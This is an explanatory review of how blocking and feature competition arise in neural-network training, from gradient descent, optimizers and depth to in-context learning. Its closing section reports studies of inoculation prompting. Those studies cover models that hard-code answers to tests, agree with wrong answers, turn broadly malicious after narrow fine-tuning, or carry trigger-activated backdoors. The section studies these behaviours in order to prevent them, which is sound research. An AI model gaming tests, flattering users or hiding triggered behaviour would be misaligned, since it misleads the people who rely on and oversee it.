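Here, blocking delays learning about B. After 100 steps the network has learned almost nothing about B, but after 10,000 it can do the task fairly well from B alone. If A also keeps training, half of the remaining improvement comes from A, and B reaches only 0.86 after 10,000 steps.

The hinge loss, an older alternative for classification, is zero once the logit passes 1 on the correct side. With A at 4, B's gradient is exactly zero, so the network never learns about B. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove for a simplified network that the logit stops growing at that threshold under the hinge loss but keeps growing under cross-entropy, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

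Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear model can classify every training example correctly, this slow growth of the weights continues without limit, and their direction approaches the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. In linear regression, by contrast, the weights settle at a finite solution (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). If A and B are equally strong features that always occur together, the widest margin gives them equal weight, so A's head start should eventually stop mattering. But this happens extremely slowly. If A starts with a logit of 4 and B with a logit of 0, training them together adds the same amount to each, so the gap stays at 4. For B's logit to reach 90 percent of A's, the two would have to be 36 and 40, which would take about 5 × 10³³ steps at a learning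 rate of 0.1.

This endless growth also requires the right answer to be always predictable, and in text it often isn't. Suppose a certain token follows a context 70 percent of the time and A gives it a probability of 0.7. The residual is −0.3 on 70 percent of the examples and +0.7 on the others, which averages to zero. B then has nothing to learn unless it has information that separates the examples where the token follows from those where it doesn't.

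Weight decay shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. If A is trainable, its prediction weakens, so some error returns and B can learn from it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the gap between a and b shrinks by 0.1 percent per step and halves about every 700 steps. Qiao derives a similar result for DeltaNet's memory, in which blocking weakens as compound training goes on if the memory also fades with each update.

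Weight decay removes the advantage a feature gets from being learned first, but a stronger feature can still suppress a weaker one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves that, in a linearised network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the response to the weaker one at the optimum that weight decay selects. In the paper's experiment on a small two-feature task, weight decay, Adam, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and longer training all failed to recover the neglected feature.

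If A is a prompt or a frozen adapter, weight decay has the opposite effect on blocking, turning the delay in the table into a permanent limit on B. It cannot shrink A, but it still pulls B towards zero, and B stops growing once that pull balances its small gradient. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and A frozen at 4, B settles at a logit of 0.81, which gives a probability of 0.69 when B appears alone. If B were trained without A, it would settle at 3.36, a probability of 0.97.

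### Adam and Muon

So far, the size of each step has been proportional to the gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, instead changes each parameter by

−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If every gradient is 28 times smaller, m and √v both shrink by a factor of 28, and the step stays the same. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, show that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the gradient. (They set to zero the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. In practice, the cancellation fails once gradients are too small compared with that constant.) In the two-component example, B would therefore begin learning at the same speed with or without A.

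Blocking returns when the same parameters also receive gradients from other data. Suppose a parameter of B gets a steady gradient of 0.018 from the blocked examples, and gradients from other data that vary around zero with a typical size of 0.5. The other data dominate √v, so the blocked signal moves the parameter by 3.6 percent of the learning rate per step. An unblocked signal of 0.5 would move it by 71 percent, about 20 times more. Adam should therefore undo much of the blocking when A explains all of the training data about equally well, but much less when B is learning other things at the same time. Random variation between batches has the same effect as other data, so even a narrow dataset may leave some blocking in place.

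Trained networks show a partial effect of this kind. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits that had a coloured patch in the corner, then swapped the patch colours for the test. Networks trained with Adam classified 86 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 66.6 percent for plain gradient descent on random batches. In another task, the top half of each image showed a digit that usually matched the label, and the bottom half showed a car or truck that always did. With the digit blacked out, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 20.6 percent with Adam and 1.7 percent without it. Adam helped the networks learn the harder feature, but they were still far from using it reliably. Both features were present from the start of training, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about blocking.

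Muon, a newer optimizer, should weaken blocking even more than Adam does if a weak residual gives B a direction of its own in the gradient. Muon treats each grid of weights as a whole and makes the update equally large in every direction that has any gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), which notes that Muon was used in training DeepSeek-V4, found that it learns features simultaneously where plain gradient descent learns them one after another. In the paper's digit task, an extra pixel also indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with plain gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon. When it was bright, networks trained with Muon learned more about the shape than those trained with plain gradient descent. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026)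 reports a more general advantage for Muon. Neither paper trains one feature before the other.

### Depth

B may have several layers, like a LoRA adapter, which multiplies two weight matrices. Suppose b = w₁w₂. The gradient for w₁ is (p − y)w₂ and the gradient for w₂ is (p − y)w₁, so each weight changes slowly while the other is small. If both weights start at 0.01, plain gradient descent without A brings b to about 1 in 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With A frozen at 4, b reaches only 0.00014 in 100 steps and takes about 2,900 steps to reach 1. A makes the first gradient 28 times smaller, as in the one-layer case. But here growth in each weight also enlarges the other's gradient, and this feedback takes far longer to build up with A.

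Depth can also enlarge a small lead when A and B train together. Suppose each is a chain of layers, and their outputs must add up to 1. Every weight starts at 0.2 in A and at 0.1 in B. Each weight's gradient is the shared residual times the product of the other weights in its chain. With squared-error loss and very small steps, training ends as follows.

| Layers in each chain | Ratio of A's output to B's at the start | Ratio at the end |
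|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | about 215 |

In a network with one layer, every weight gains the same amount, so the ratio of A's weights to B's falls. With two layers, every weight grows by the same percentage, so the ratio stays the same. With three or more, A's weights grow by a larger percentage than B's, and nearly all of the learning goes to A. Arora and colleagues conclude more generally that depth favours movement in directions that training has already taken.

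Large learning rates can partly reverse this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that the loss is more sharply curved around a solution that uses a single pathway than around one that divides the output among several. When the steps are too large for that curvature, each step overshoots, and the resulting oscillations gradually shift output from the dominant pathway to the others. Their proof covers linear networks, but they observed the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network with two pathways.

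The slow start also depends on small initial weights. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, a four-layer linear network that started near zero made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, but it improved immediately when each layer started close to passing its input through unchanged. Large language models have connections that carry signals past each layer, and fine-tuning starts from weights that are already trained. So the extra delay should matter most for newly added weights, such as those in a new adapter, and less for the model's existing weights.

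### Blocking, overshadowing and saturation

B can have a small gradient even when A isn't blocking it. In overshadowing, A and B are trained together from the start, and each learns part of the prediction. In saturation, the model already gives the right answers without A, so little error remains for any component to learn from. The table compares these cases after 1,000 steps in the one-layer cross-entropy example, using plain gradient descent without weight decay.

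| Case | Starting logits | Size of the first residual | Probability of the right answer from B alone at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| B trained by itself | b = 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Overshadowing | a = 0, b = 0, both trainable | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| Blocking | a = 4 and frozen, b = 0 | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| Saturation | b = 4, no A | 0.018 | 0.99 |

Blocking and saturation produce the same small residual, so their training logs would look nearly the same. Running the model without A before training distinguishes them. If the loss is still low, the model is saturated and B already produces the behaviour. If the loss rises sharply, the low loss depended on A, and A can block B. Testing for overshadowing instead requires comparing B trained alone with B trained alongside a previously untrained A.

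Overshadowing can become very close to blocking during a single training run. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes pathways in a network as racing to fit the data, and works out when one pathway will finish learning before another has begun. The slower pathway is then in the same position as Kamin's light, although nobody trained the faster one in advance.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of competition. In their model, every example of one class contains feature 1, but only a fraction also contain feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the presence of either is enough to identify the class. The better the network learns feature 1, the more slowly it learns feature 2, because the strength of feature 1 is in the denominator of feature 2's growth rate. Suppose feature 2 is in 10 percent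 of the examples and training stops when the network is 99.99 percent confident on an input with only feature 1. They prove that its confidence on an input with only feature 2 is then at most 72 percent. The proof makes strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights, and the low figure also partly reflects how rarely feature 2 occurs.

They then tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, after making all the dogs bright and all the cats dark. A deep network trained on these images with Adam and no regularisation classified the altered test images perfectly, but only 43.2 percent of the original ones correctly. They concluded that brightness had starved the features that normally distinguish the animals. The result shows that the network relied on brightness, but not how much it had learned about shape. The original photographs also vary in brightness, so the network could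 have learned something about ears and whiskers and still been misled by brightness. Measuring what it had learned about shape would require test images with the same brightness for both animals, just as Kamin tested the light with the noise switched off.

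## Experiments on blocking and feature competition in networks

Few experiments on networks train one feature first and add another later, as Kamin did. Most train several features together and measure which one the network uses, so they test overshadowing more directly than blocking. They are still relevant to blocking because the same shared error drives both effects, and some of them also test the neglected feature on its own.

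### Gradient starvation

The best-known work on this competition is *Gradient Starvation*, which Pezeshki and colleagues first posted in 2020. In its simplest experiment, a two-layer network had to separate two crescents of points on a plane. In one version, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Pezeshki and colleagues then shifted the points slightly, which opened a gap of 0.1 between the classes. The network now separated the classes using only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to some points. Once the horizontal coordinate had classified the points correctly, their residuals were small, so little gradient remained to learn anything else.

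According to the paper's theorem, a stronger feature reduces a network's final response to a weaker one. This is a theory of overshadowing because it compares networks after training and does not depend on which feature the network learned first.

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the logit:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × logit²

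Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which raises the loss for very confident answers. Each example's loss is therefore lowest at a moderate logit. Once the network reaches that logit on examples where the dominant feature is strong, it can reduce the loss further only by improving on examples where that feature is weak or misleading.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling by training networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in coloured handwritten images. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75 percent. Ordinary training reached 23.7 percent on the test and spectral decoupling reached 68.4 percent. Both networks scored 9.4 percent on images with the colour but no digit, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary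 network was much more confident in its predictions from colour, and colour usually outweighed shape when the two disagreed. They chose the strength of the spectral decoupling penalty with access to the test images, so a developer who did not know about the colour problem might not do as well.

Spectral decoupling would not undo blocking in Kamin's design, because it depends on examples for which the dominant feature is not enough. If A and B always occur together, and A already brings every example to the logit that minimizes its loss, the gradient for B is exactly zero. Under plain cross-entropy it would be small but positive.

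*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) looked for starvation in larger models by measuring gradients in models that combine images with another kind of data. When each kind of data had its own route to the output but shared one loss, the gradient for the weaker, visual route rose briefly, then collapsed as the stronger route removed the shared error. An additional loss prevented this collapse. This agrees with the calculation that A cannot block B if B has its own loss, although the size of a gradient does not show how much the visual route had learned.

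Two other papers describe which features networks tend to favor. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers often rely on a few coarse patterns even when the many fine-grained ones predict the label better. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, similarly favor syntax over meaning because the loss has higher curvature in the directions that encode syntax.

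The competition can also reverse during training. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), individual units in a network trained on coloured digits relied increasingly on colour until a single large update reset them. The paper attributes these updates to images in which colour predicted the wrong answer. This is consistent with the residual driving learning, since a confident mistake produces a large error.

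### Training one pathway before another

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, came closer to Kamin's order of training. They were interested in the finding that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life permanently impairs vision in that eye, while covering it later does not. The usual explanation is that the brain becomes less able to change with age. Kleinman and colleagues asked whether competition between the eyes could produce the same result in a network whose ability to learn never declines.

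Kleinman and colleagues used a network that sent the same input through two pathways, A and B, and added the outputs. Each pathway had four layers, with no nonlinear steps between them. The task consisted of several independent patterns linking inputs to outputs, and the researchers could measure how well each pathway learned each pattern. When they didn't intervene, the two pathways learned each pattern about equally. They then froze B's weights for 150 passes through the data, starting at different times.

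| Start of the freeze | What B had learned by the end |
|---|---|
| Pass 0 | Almost nothing; A had learned every pattern |
| Pass 400 | Its usual share of the patterns learned before the freeze, and little of the four weakest |
| Pass 750 | Its usual share of every pattern |

B could learn normally once the early freeze ended, but by then A had already removed the error. The effect grew with depth, as we would expect from the previous section's calculations for chains of layers. Kleinman and colleagues saw similar dynamics in nonlinear networks.

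They also ran an experiment that rules out a general loss of B's ability to learn. They froze B for the first 200 passes and permanently prevented A from learning one of the patterns. After the freeze, B learned only that pattern. This works somewhat like Kamin's control group, because B had the same history for every pattern but A left an error on only one of them.

The design still differs from Kamin's. Both pathways received the same input, whereas Kamin's noise and light were different cues. The light was also absent during pretraining, whereas B added a small, fixed output to the sum. The experiment is therefore more like training an adapter while the main model is frozen, then training both. It also used squared-error loss, and B's disadvantage might slowly shrink under cross-entropy.

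A second set of experiments shows when earlier learning affects how a network handles new examples. Kleinman and colleagues trained a three-layer network to fill in a 100 by 100 table of numbers from a sample of its entries. They first used a table built from ten underlying patterns, then a different table built from five. With 2,000 known entries, long pretraining left the network with extra patterns that fitted those entries but made its predictions for the missing ones worse. The network found the correct five patterns regardless of pretraining when it had 4,000 known entries. An old solution can persist if it also fits the new data, but enough new data can rule it out.

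### Represented but not used

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the other feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In one training set, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. When bird and background disagreed, the trained network's accuracy was as low as 38.4 percent. On a plain grey background, its accuracy on the worse of the two bird types was 94 percent, compared with 95.5 percent for a network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds.

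Testing the birds on a grey background resembles Kamin's test of the light alone, and it shows almost no loss of learning about the birds. But the network had already been trained on many ordinary photographs, so it probably had useful features for birds from the start. Accuracy can also miss blocking. In the cross-entropy example in the previous section, the probability of the right answer for B alone was 0.74 after training with A and 0.99 after training without it, but both networks would score 100 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a whole picture were close to the sum of the logits for the bird and the background. The network could therefore have learned enough about birds to classify them on grey, but not enough to outweigh a misleading background.

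Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of a harder pair: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When both halves always predicted the label in training, accuracy fell to 0 percent on the worst group of test images in which the halves disagreed. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features, using images in which the two halves varied independently. It identified the bottom half accurately for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

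This result changed when the top half was wrong in only 1 percent of the training images. The linear classifier could then identify the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained on them alone. The residual helps explain why so few exceptions matter. If the top half contributes a logit of 4, each ordinary image leaves an error of 0.018 and each exception leaves an error of 0.98, so exceptions making up 1 percent of the images would supply more than a third of the remaining error.

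Kirichenko and colleagues used this to repair trained networks, with a method they called deep feature reweighting. They replaced only the network's last layer, training the new one on a small dataset without the misleading correlation. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on a standard set of bird images and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on a test of hair colour in celebrity photographs. On a language task where words such as "never" were the shortcut, it rose from 65.9 to 74.7 percent. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that features from ordinary training worked about as well for this purpose as features from methods designed to improve accuracy on the worst group.

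*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that the repair works badly when the intended feature predicts the label less reliably than the shortcut does. Training can then leave the network with worse features than it had before. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks gradually lost the shortcut as they learned the intended feature if the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label, but kept both features if the correlation was strong.

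Competition therefore mainly affects how much a feature influences the output, though it can keep the network from representing a feature at all if that feature is much harder than the shortcut and the shortcut has no exceptions. Lampinen (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of each input. Features that were simpler or learned earlier took up more of the internal representation, even when the networks computed all of them equally well. In a follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), training the harder feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Because these networks had to report every feature, learning one could not remove the error for another. A weak internal signal is therefore poor evidence of blocking unless the experiment also tests whether the network can use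 the feature.

### Blocking inside an attention layer's memory

A language model can also learn while it reads, without any change to its weights. Its attention layers connect each new token with information from earlier ones, so the model can use a fact or pattern that appeared a few sentences before. Qiao adapted conditioning experiments to test this short-lived memory, using sequences of cues and outcomes instead of noises and shocks.

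DeltaNet, the design described in the previous section, stores associations in a grid of numbers, S. Each pair it reads consists of a key k, which corresponds to the cue, and a value v, which corresponds to the outcome. It updates the grid by

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

where Sk is the value that the memory currently returns for that key, β is the size of the step, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. If k lists the cues present on a trial, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with v in place of λ and Sk in place of ΣV.

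Qiao measured blocking with an index that compares a model that first reads A with the outcome and a control that first reads another cue, C, with the outcome. Both then read A and B together with the outcome. The index is 1 minus the first model's response to B divided by the control's. If the cues do not overlap and the layer represents A and B together as their sum, then for DeltaNet

blocking index = 1 − (1 − β)ᵖ

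where p is the number of pretraining trials. With β = 0.3 and eight trials, the index is 0.942. It equals the share of the outcome that A already predicts, and the number of compound trials does not affect it.

These conditions do not hold exactly in trained layers, so Qiao also tested small models trained only to recall pairs from a sequence, with no blocking experiments in their training data. The main measure was a summation test. After four pretraining trials and four compound trials, the model received B together with another cue, G, that predicted a different outcome. The answer should lean towards G's outcome if B had been blocked, and otherwise be a mixture of the two outcomes.

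DeltaNet scored 0.259 on this test. A similar layer that adds each new pair without subtracting what it already predicts scored 0.020, and standard softmax attention scored 0.006. With two layers, the scores were nearly unchanged, at 0.253 for DeltaNet and 0.021 for the version without error correction. Blocking in DeltaNet also increased with the number of pretraining trials, as it did in Kamin's rats. When Qiao made the cues more similar, DeltaNet's score fell to 0.170. These scores are on a different scale from the formula's 0.942, so only their sign and order are comparable.

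Softmax attention should not produce blocking. It keeps a separate entry for every earlier token and produces its output by averaging the relevant ones, so it stores B with its outcome whether or not A predicted that outcome. Error correction alone does not determine every kind of blocking. At each step, MesaNet recalculates the best fit to all the input so far, and Qiao proved that training A alone after the compound should reduce its response to B almost to zero. DeltaNet, like the basic Rescorla-Wagner rule, does not show this backward blocking when the cues are distinct.

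All of this concerns memory that forms while the model reads a text and disappears when the text ends. A model with softmax attention could therefore show no blocking in its short-term memory and still show it during fine-tuning, because gradient descent corrects errors whatever kind of attention the model uses. Qiao notes that two larger models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, combine softmax attention with layers that correct errors, but did not test either.

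### When the context already contains the answer

In-context learning, which uses information in the current text, can also compete with in-weights learning, which stores information in the parameters more slowly. If the model can already predict the next token from that text, little error is left to train the weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied this competition in a two-layer transformer.

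Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the model to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, so the model could copy the right label from the context. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also have memorised the labels.

The model memorised almost none of the labels in a form it could use without the context. When neither the right label nor a matching character appeared in the sequence, accuracy was 0.08 percent, against a chance level of about 0.008 percent. But when the right label appeared next to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7 percent of the time. The weights had stored enough to choose between two labels in the context, but not enough to produce the right label unaided. This is roughly what one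 would expect from the shared error, since the context had already narrowed 12,800 possible labels to two.

The experiment does not show that the context caused the gap. The network may have been too small to memorise 12,800 labels however it was trained, and Singh and colleagues saw more context-free learning with 1,600 classes and fewer examples per class. A proper control would train the same network on the same characters without the answers in the context.

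Another of their experiments is closer to blocking. They first trained networks on sequences in which the right label appeared next to the wrong character, so that only the mixed strategy, which combines stored knowledge with labels in the context, would work. They then switched to the normal sequences, in which copying would also work. Networks that had only begun to learn the mixed strategy copied from the context for a while, but networks that had fully learned it never did. Kamin's rats showed a similar difference between four and sixteen pretraining trials.

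The two strategies use some of the same weights, so the absence of an error may not be the whole explanation. When Singh and colleagues took the second layer from late in pretraining and held it fixed, a network could not learn to copy, even from data that required copying. Pretraining may therefore have made those weights less suitable for copying, as well as removing the error needed to learn it. Sharing weights can also help. With a second layer from an intermediate stage of pretraining, networks learned to copy from data on which networks trained from scratch struggled. In animals, too, pretraining one cue sometimes increases learning about another.

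In normal training, copying appeared first, but the mixed strategy later replaced it. Copying may have failed to block the mixed strategy because it was imperfect, since the model had to match two different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, copying persisted, and the same happened in a 12-layer model. This fits the idea that a strategy that leaves little error is hard to replace, although identical drawings also make copying easier to learn.

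Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, varied whether a network could solve a task from examples in its context. They first trained the network on many sorting tasks with simple rules, until it could infer a new rule from such examples, and then fine-tuned it on one new task. When a single feature determined the category and the examples were grouped by category, the network was nearly perfect from the start, so the loss was small and little was learned in the weights. When the category depended on two features together, the network failed to infer the rule from context, and much more was learned in the weights. The tasks also differed in difficulty, so this comparison is less controlled than Kamin's. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) describes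 a related result from the same team, in which networks were more likely to remember a task the harder it was for them to complete correctly.

In large language models, learning can also be split between the context and the weights, though the context does not always account for more of it. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) trained a model's weights while also improving its prompt, then tested all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts. The new weights and the new prompt both contributed on two of the tasks, but on mathematics nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The paper suggests that learning through the prompt can reduce how far the weights need to move. The mathematics result shows that an evolving prompt does not prevent learning in the weights if the prompt contributes little to the right answers.

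Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning from context with learning in the weights on 109 tasks that required several steps, such as repairing software. Keeping earlier attempts in the context raised the success rate from 28.8 to 49.4 percent. Adding reinforcement learning raised it only to 51.6 percent. The small gain could mean that the context had left little to learn, or that the remaining tasks were too hard. Records of the attempts show that with earlier attempts in the context, the model often skipped checks that the current task needed, and that reinforcement learning restored some of them. The weights apparently learned something that the context had failed to supply. The study does not show what the weights failed to learn, because Mirtaheri and colleagues did not remove the context after training and compare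 the result with weights trained without it.

### Which experiments use Kamin's design

Kamin trained cue A, then A with B, and then tested B alone. Qiao's experiment is the clearest equivalent, and it also includes a control pretrained on another cue. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) follows the same order in a model of the brain. One cue fully predicts the outcome before a second is added, and the model learns almost nothing about the second. However, surprise sets the learning rate in that model, so the result confirms that the rule works as intended but provides little evidence about ordinary gradient descent. The other experiments differ from Kamin's in more important ways.

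| Experiment | What came first | Main difference from Kamin's design |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao | Cue A | Learning takes place in temporary memory, with fixed weights |
| Kleinman and colleagues, frozen pathway | Pathway A | Both pathways receive the same input |
| Singh and colleagues, pretrained strategy | The mixed strategy | The two strategies share weights |
| Russin and colleagues | The ability to infer simple rules from context | The comparison tasks differ in difficulty |
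| *Gradient Starvation* | Neither feature | Both features are present from the start, as in overshadowing |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Neither feature, though some networks had earlier training on photographs | The same, but with separate tests of the neglected feature |

Kleinman and colleagues provide the best evidence of blocking in weights trained by gradient descent, because B learned only the pattern that A could not learn. Their networks were small and mostly linear. None of these experiments applies Kamin's full design, including the control, to the weights of a large language model.

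## Prompts that account for unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning

Inoculation prompting applies something close to Kamin's procedure to the training of large language models. When training data contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how to stop a trait from spreading beyond the training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could still learn useful skills from flawed examples.

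### Hard-coded test answers

One of Wichers and colleagues' examples uses programming exercises. Each exercise describes a function and shows one test that the function must pass. In the flawed data, every solution simply returns the answer that the test expects. If the task is to square a number and the test checks that 3 gives 9, the "solution" returns 9 for any input. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a check without doing the task that the check is supposed to measure. Inoculation then takes three steps:

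1. Add an instruction to every training prompt, telling the model that its code should pass the given test and fail on all other inputs.
2. Fine-tune the model on the same hard-coded solutions as before.
3. Remove the instruction, give the model new exercises, and check its code against tests that it has not seen.

The instruction corresponds to the noise in Kamin's experiment, because earlier training has taught the model to follow instructions. The model's general disposition to hard-code corresponds to the light. Suppose that, at the point in a solution where hard-coding begins, the model assigns it a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. The instruction then reduces the residual from 0.95 to 0.2, so the general disposition receives about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get.

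The parallel is inexact because the model's response to the instruction depends on the same trainable parameters as the rest of its behaviour, so training can strengthen that response too. An experimenter also cannot leave out a disposition during pretraining the way Kamin left out the light, because a disposition is not a separate input.

Wichers and colleagues tried four such instructions on Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. With two of them, the model solved more exercises correctly than it had before fine-tuning, even though every solution in the training data was a cheat. The researchers think the model still learned code syntax and instruction-following from the cheats. Irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the language C#, worked much less well, so the difference between the training and test prompts does not explain the result on its own.

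### Which traits a prompt blocks

Tan and colleagues tested how selective the method is. They fine-tuned models on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and then asked them general questions. GPT-4.1 normally picked up both habits. When it was trained with a prompt to speak Spanish, it almost never answered in Spanish afterwards but often used capitals. When it was trained with a prompt to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

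Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, with a prompt asking it to be helpful and concise. After inoculation against Spanish, 75 percent of its answers were in capitalised English, compared with 2 percent without inoculation. After inoculation against capitals, 96 percent were in uncapitalised Spanish, compared with 0 percent without inoculation. The 75 percent figure fell to 35 percent when the test prompt no longer asked the model to be concise.

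They also studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on three narrow datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. All three made the model give some malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated these answers. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, which makes sense if the prompt accounted for the apparent malice in the data but not for the details of the code. A prompt that described the insecure code also worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention any flaw had no effect.

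Tan and colleagues tested prompts against a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without one. The "evil assistant" prompt gave little protection, probably because it predicted insecure code even for the half of the data that was secure. A prompt describing an assistant that was evil only when the message contained "an unusual token" worked well, even though it did not name the trigger.

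Their subliminal-learning result is harder to interpret. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it generate about 30,000 lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on them. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 10 to 25 percent. Prompts about loving owls, used during fine-tuning, prevented this increase. A prompt about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to give extra weight to the word "owl" rather than to be fond of the animal.

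Another experiment, by Tan and colleagues, comes close to Kamin's order of training. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers and tested it as Bob. When the second stage used a generic assistant prompt, the model spoke German as Bob too, but when it used the Alice prompt, which already predicted German, the model kept speaking Spanish. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt gave no protection, although that model had never learned to speak Spanish as Bob. A closer match to Kamin's control would run the second stage under a third name that the model already associated with some other language. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capitals, a learned association protected against Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, but was less effective against capitals.

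### Stronger prompts usually protect better

If inoculation works by reducing prediction error, a prompt that elicits more of the unwanted behaviour before training should leave less of it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings by correlating how strongly each prompt elicited the behaviour with how well training with that prompt prevented it.

| Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
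|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises with hard-coded solutions | Hard-coding | 0.57 (Mixtral model) |
| Restaurant reviews in which only those mentioning ambiance had high ratings | Rating by mentions of ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |

Developers can therefore choose a prompt without fine-tuning, by measuring how strongly each candidate elicits the unwanted behaviour. But the correlations include neutral and irrelevant prompts, so they partly reflect the gap between those and the relevant ones, and are less informative about which relevant prompt to choose. In the maths setting, three prompts elicited a lot of agreement but protected poorly. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if..." also made the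 prompt much less effective.

The maths setting also shows that a prompt can act narrowly, blocking only the behaviour it predicts. Praise and agreement always occurred together in the training data. Training with prompts instructing the model to praise the user reduced praise afterwards, but the model still agreed with wrong answers.

### The mechanism as a formula

Wichers and colleagues propose that the instruction removes "optimization pressure" to internalise the behaviour, because a model that already behaves that way when asked has no need to change. An appendix to their paper turns this into a simple model:

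ΔT = k(T* − Tₛ)

where

- ΔT is how much training changes the trait when the instruction is absent;
- T* is the level of the trait that the training data reward;
- Tₛ is the level that the untrained model shows with the instruction;
- k is the share of the change under the instruction that carries over when the instruction is gone.

The term in brackets has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner error, with T* in place of λ and Tₛ in place of the summed prediction. Suppose the data show a trait at 90 on a 100-point scale and, before fine-tuning, the model shows it at 10 without the instruction and at 80 with it. If k is 1, ordinary fine-tuning raises the score without the instruction to 90, while inoculated fine-tuning raises it only to 20. If the instruction elicited the trait at 100 instead, fine-tuning with it would lower that score to 0. This drop is equivalent to overexpectation, and Wichers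 and colleagues observed a case of it.

They estimated k with GPT-4.1 mini by measuring eight traits under four combinations of data and instruction. k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large effects. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, two equally salient cues would share the remaining error, so k would be 0.5. A value near 1 means that little of what the model learned in this task was tied to the instruction. This is useful for wanted traits, which have to remain after the developer removes the instruction.

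The formula describes the end of training and assumes that the model fully matches the data under the training prompt. The residual formula for cross-entropy describes each step and implies that inoculation should wear off, because the error never reaches zero. In preliminary experiments on code and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that longer training weakened the protection. They suspect that training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, which could also explain the result. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) directly investigates the gradients under inoculation.

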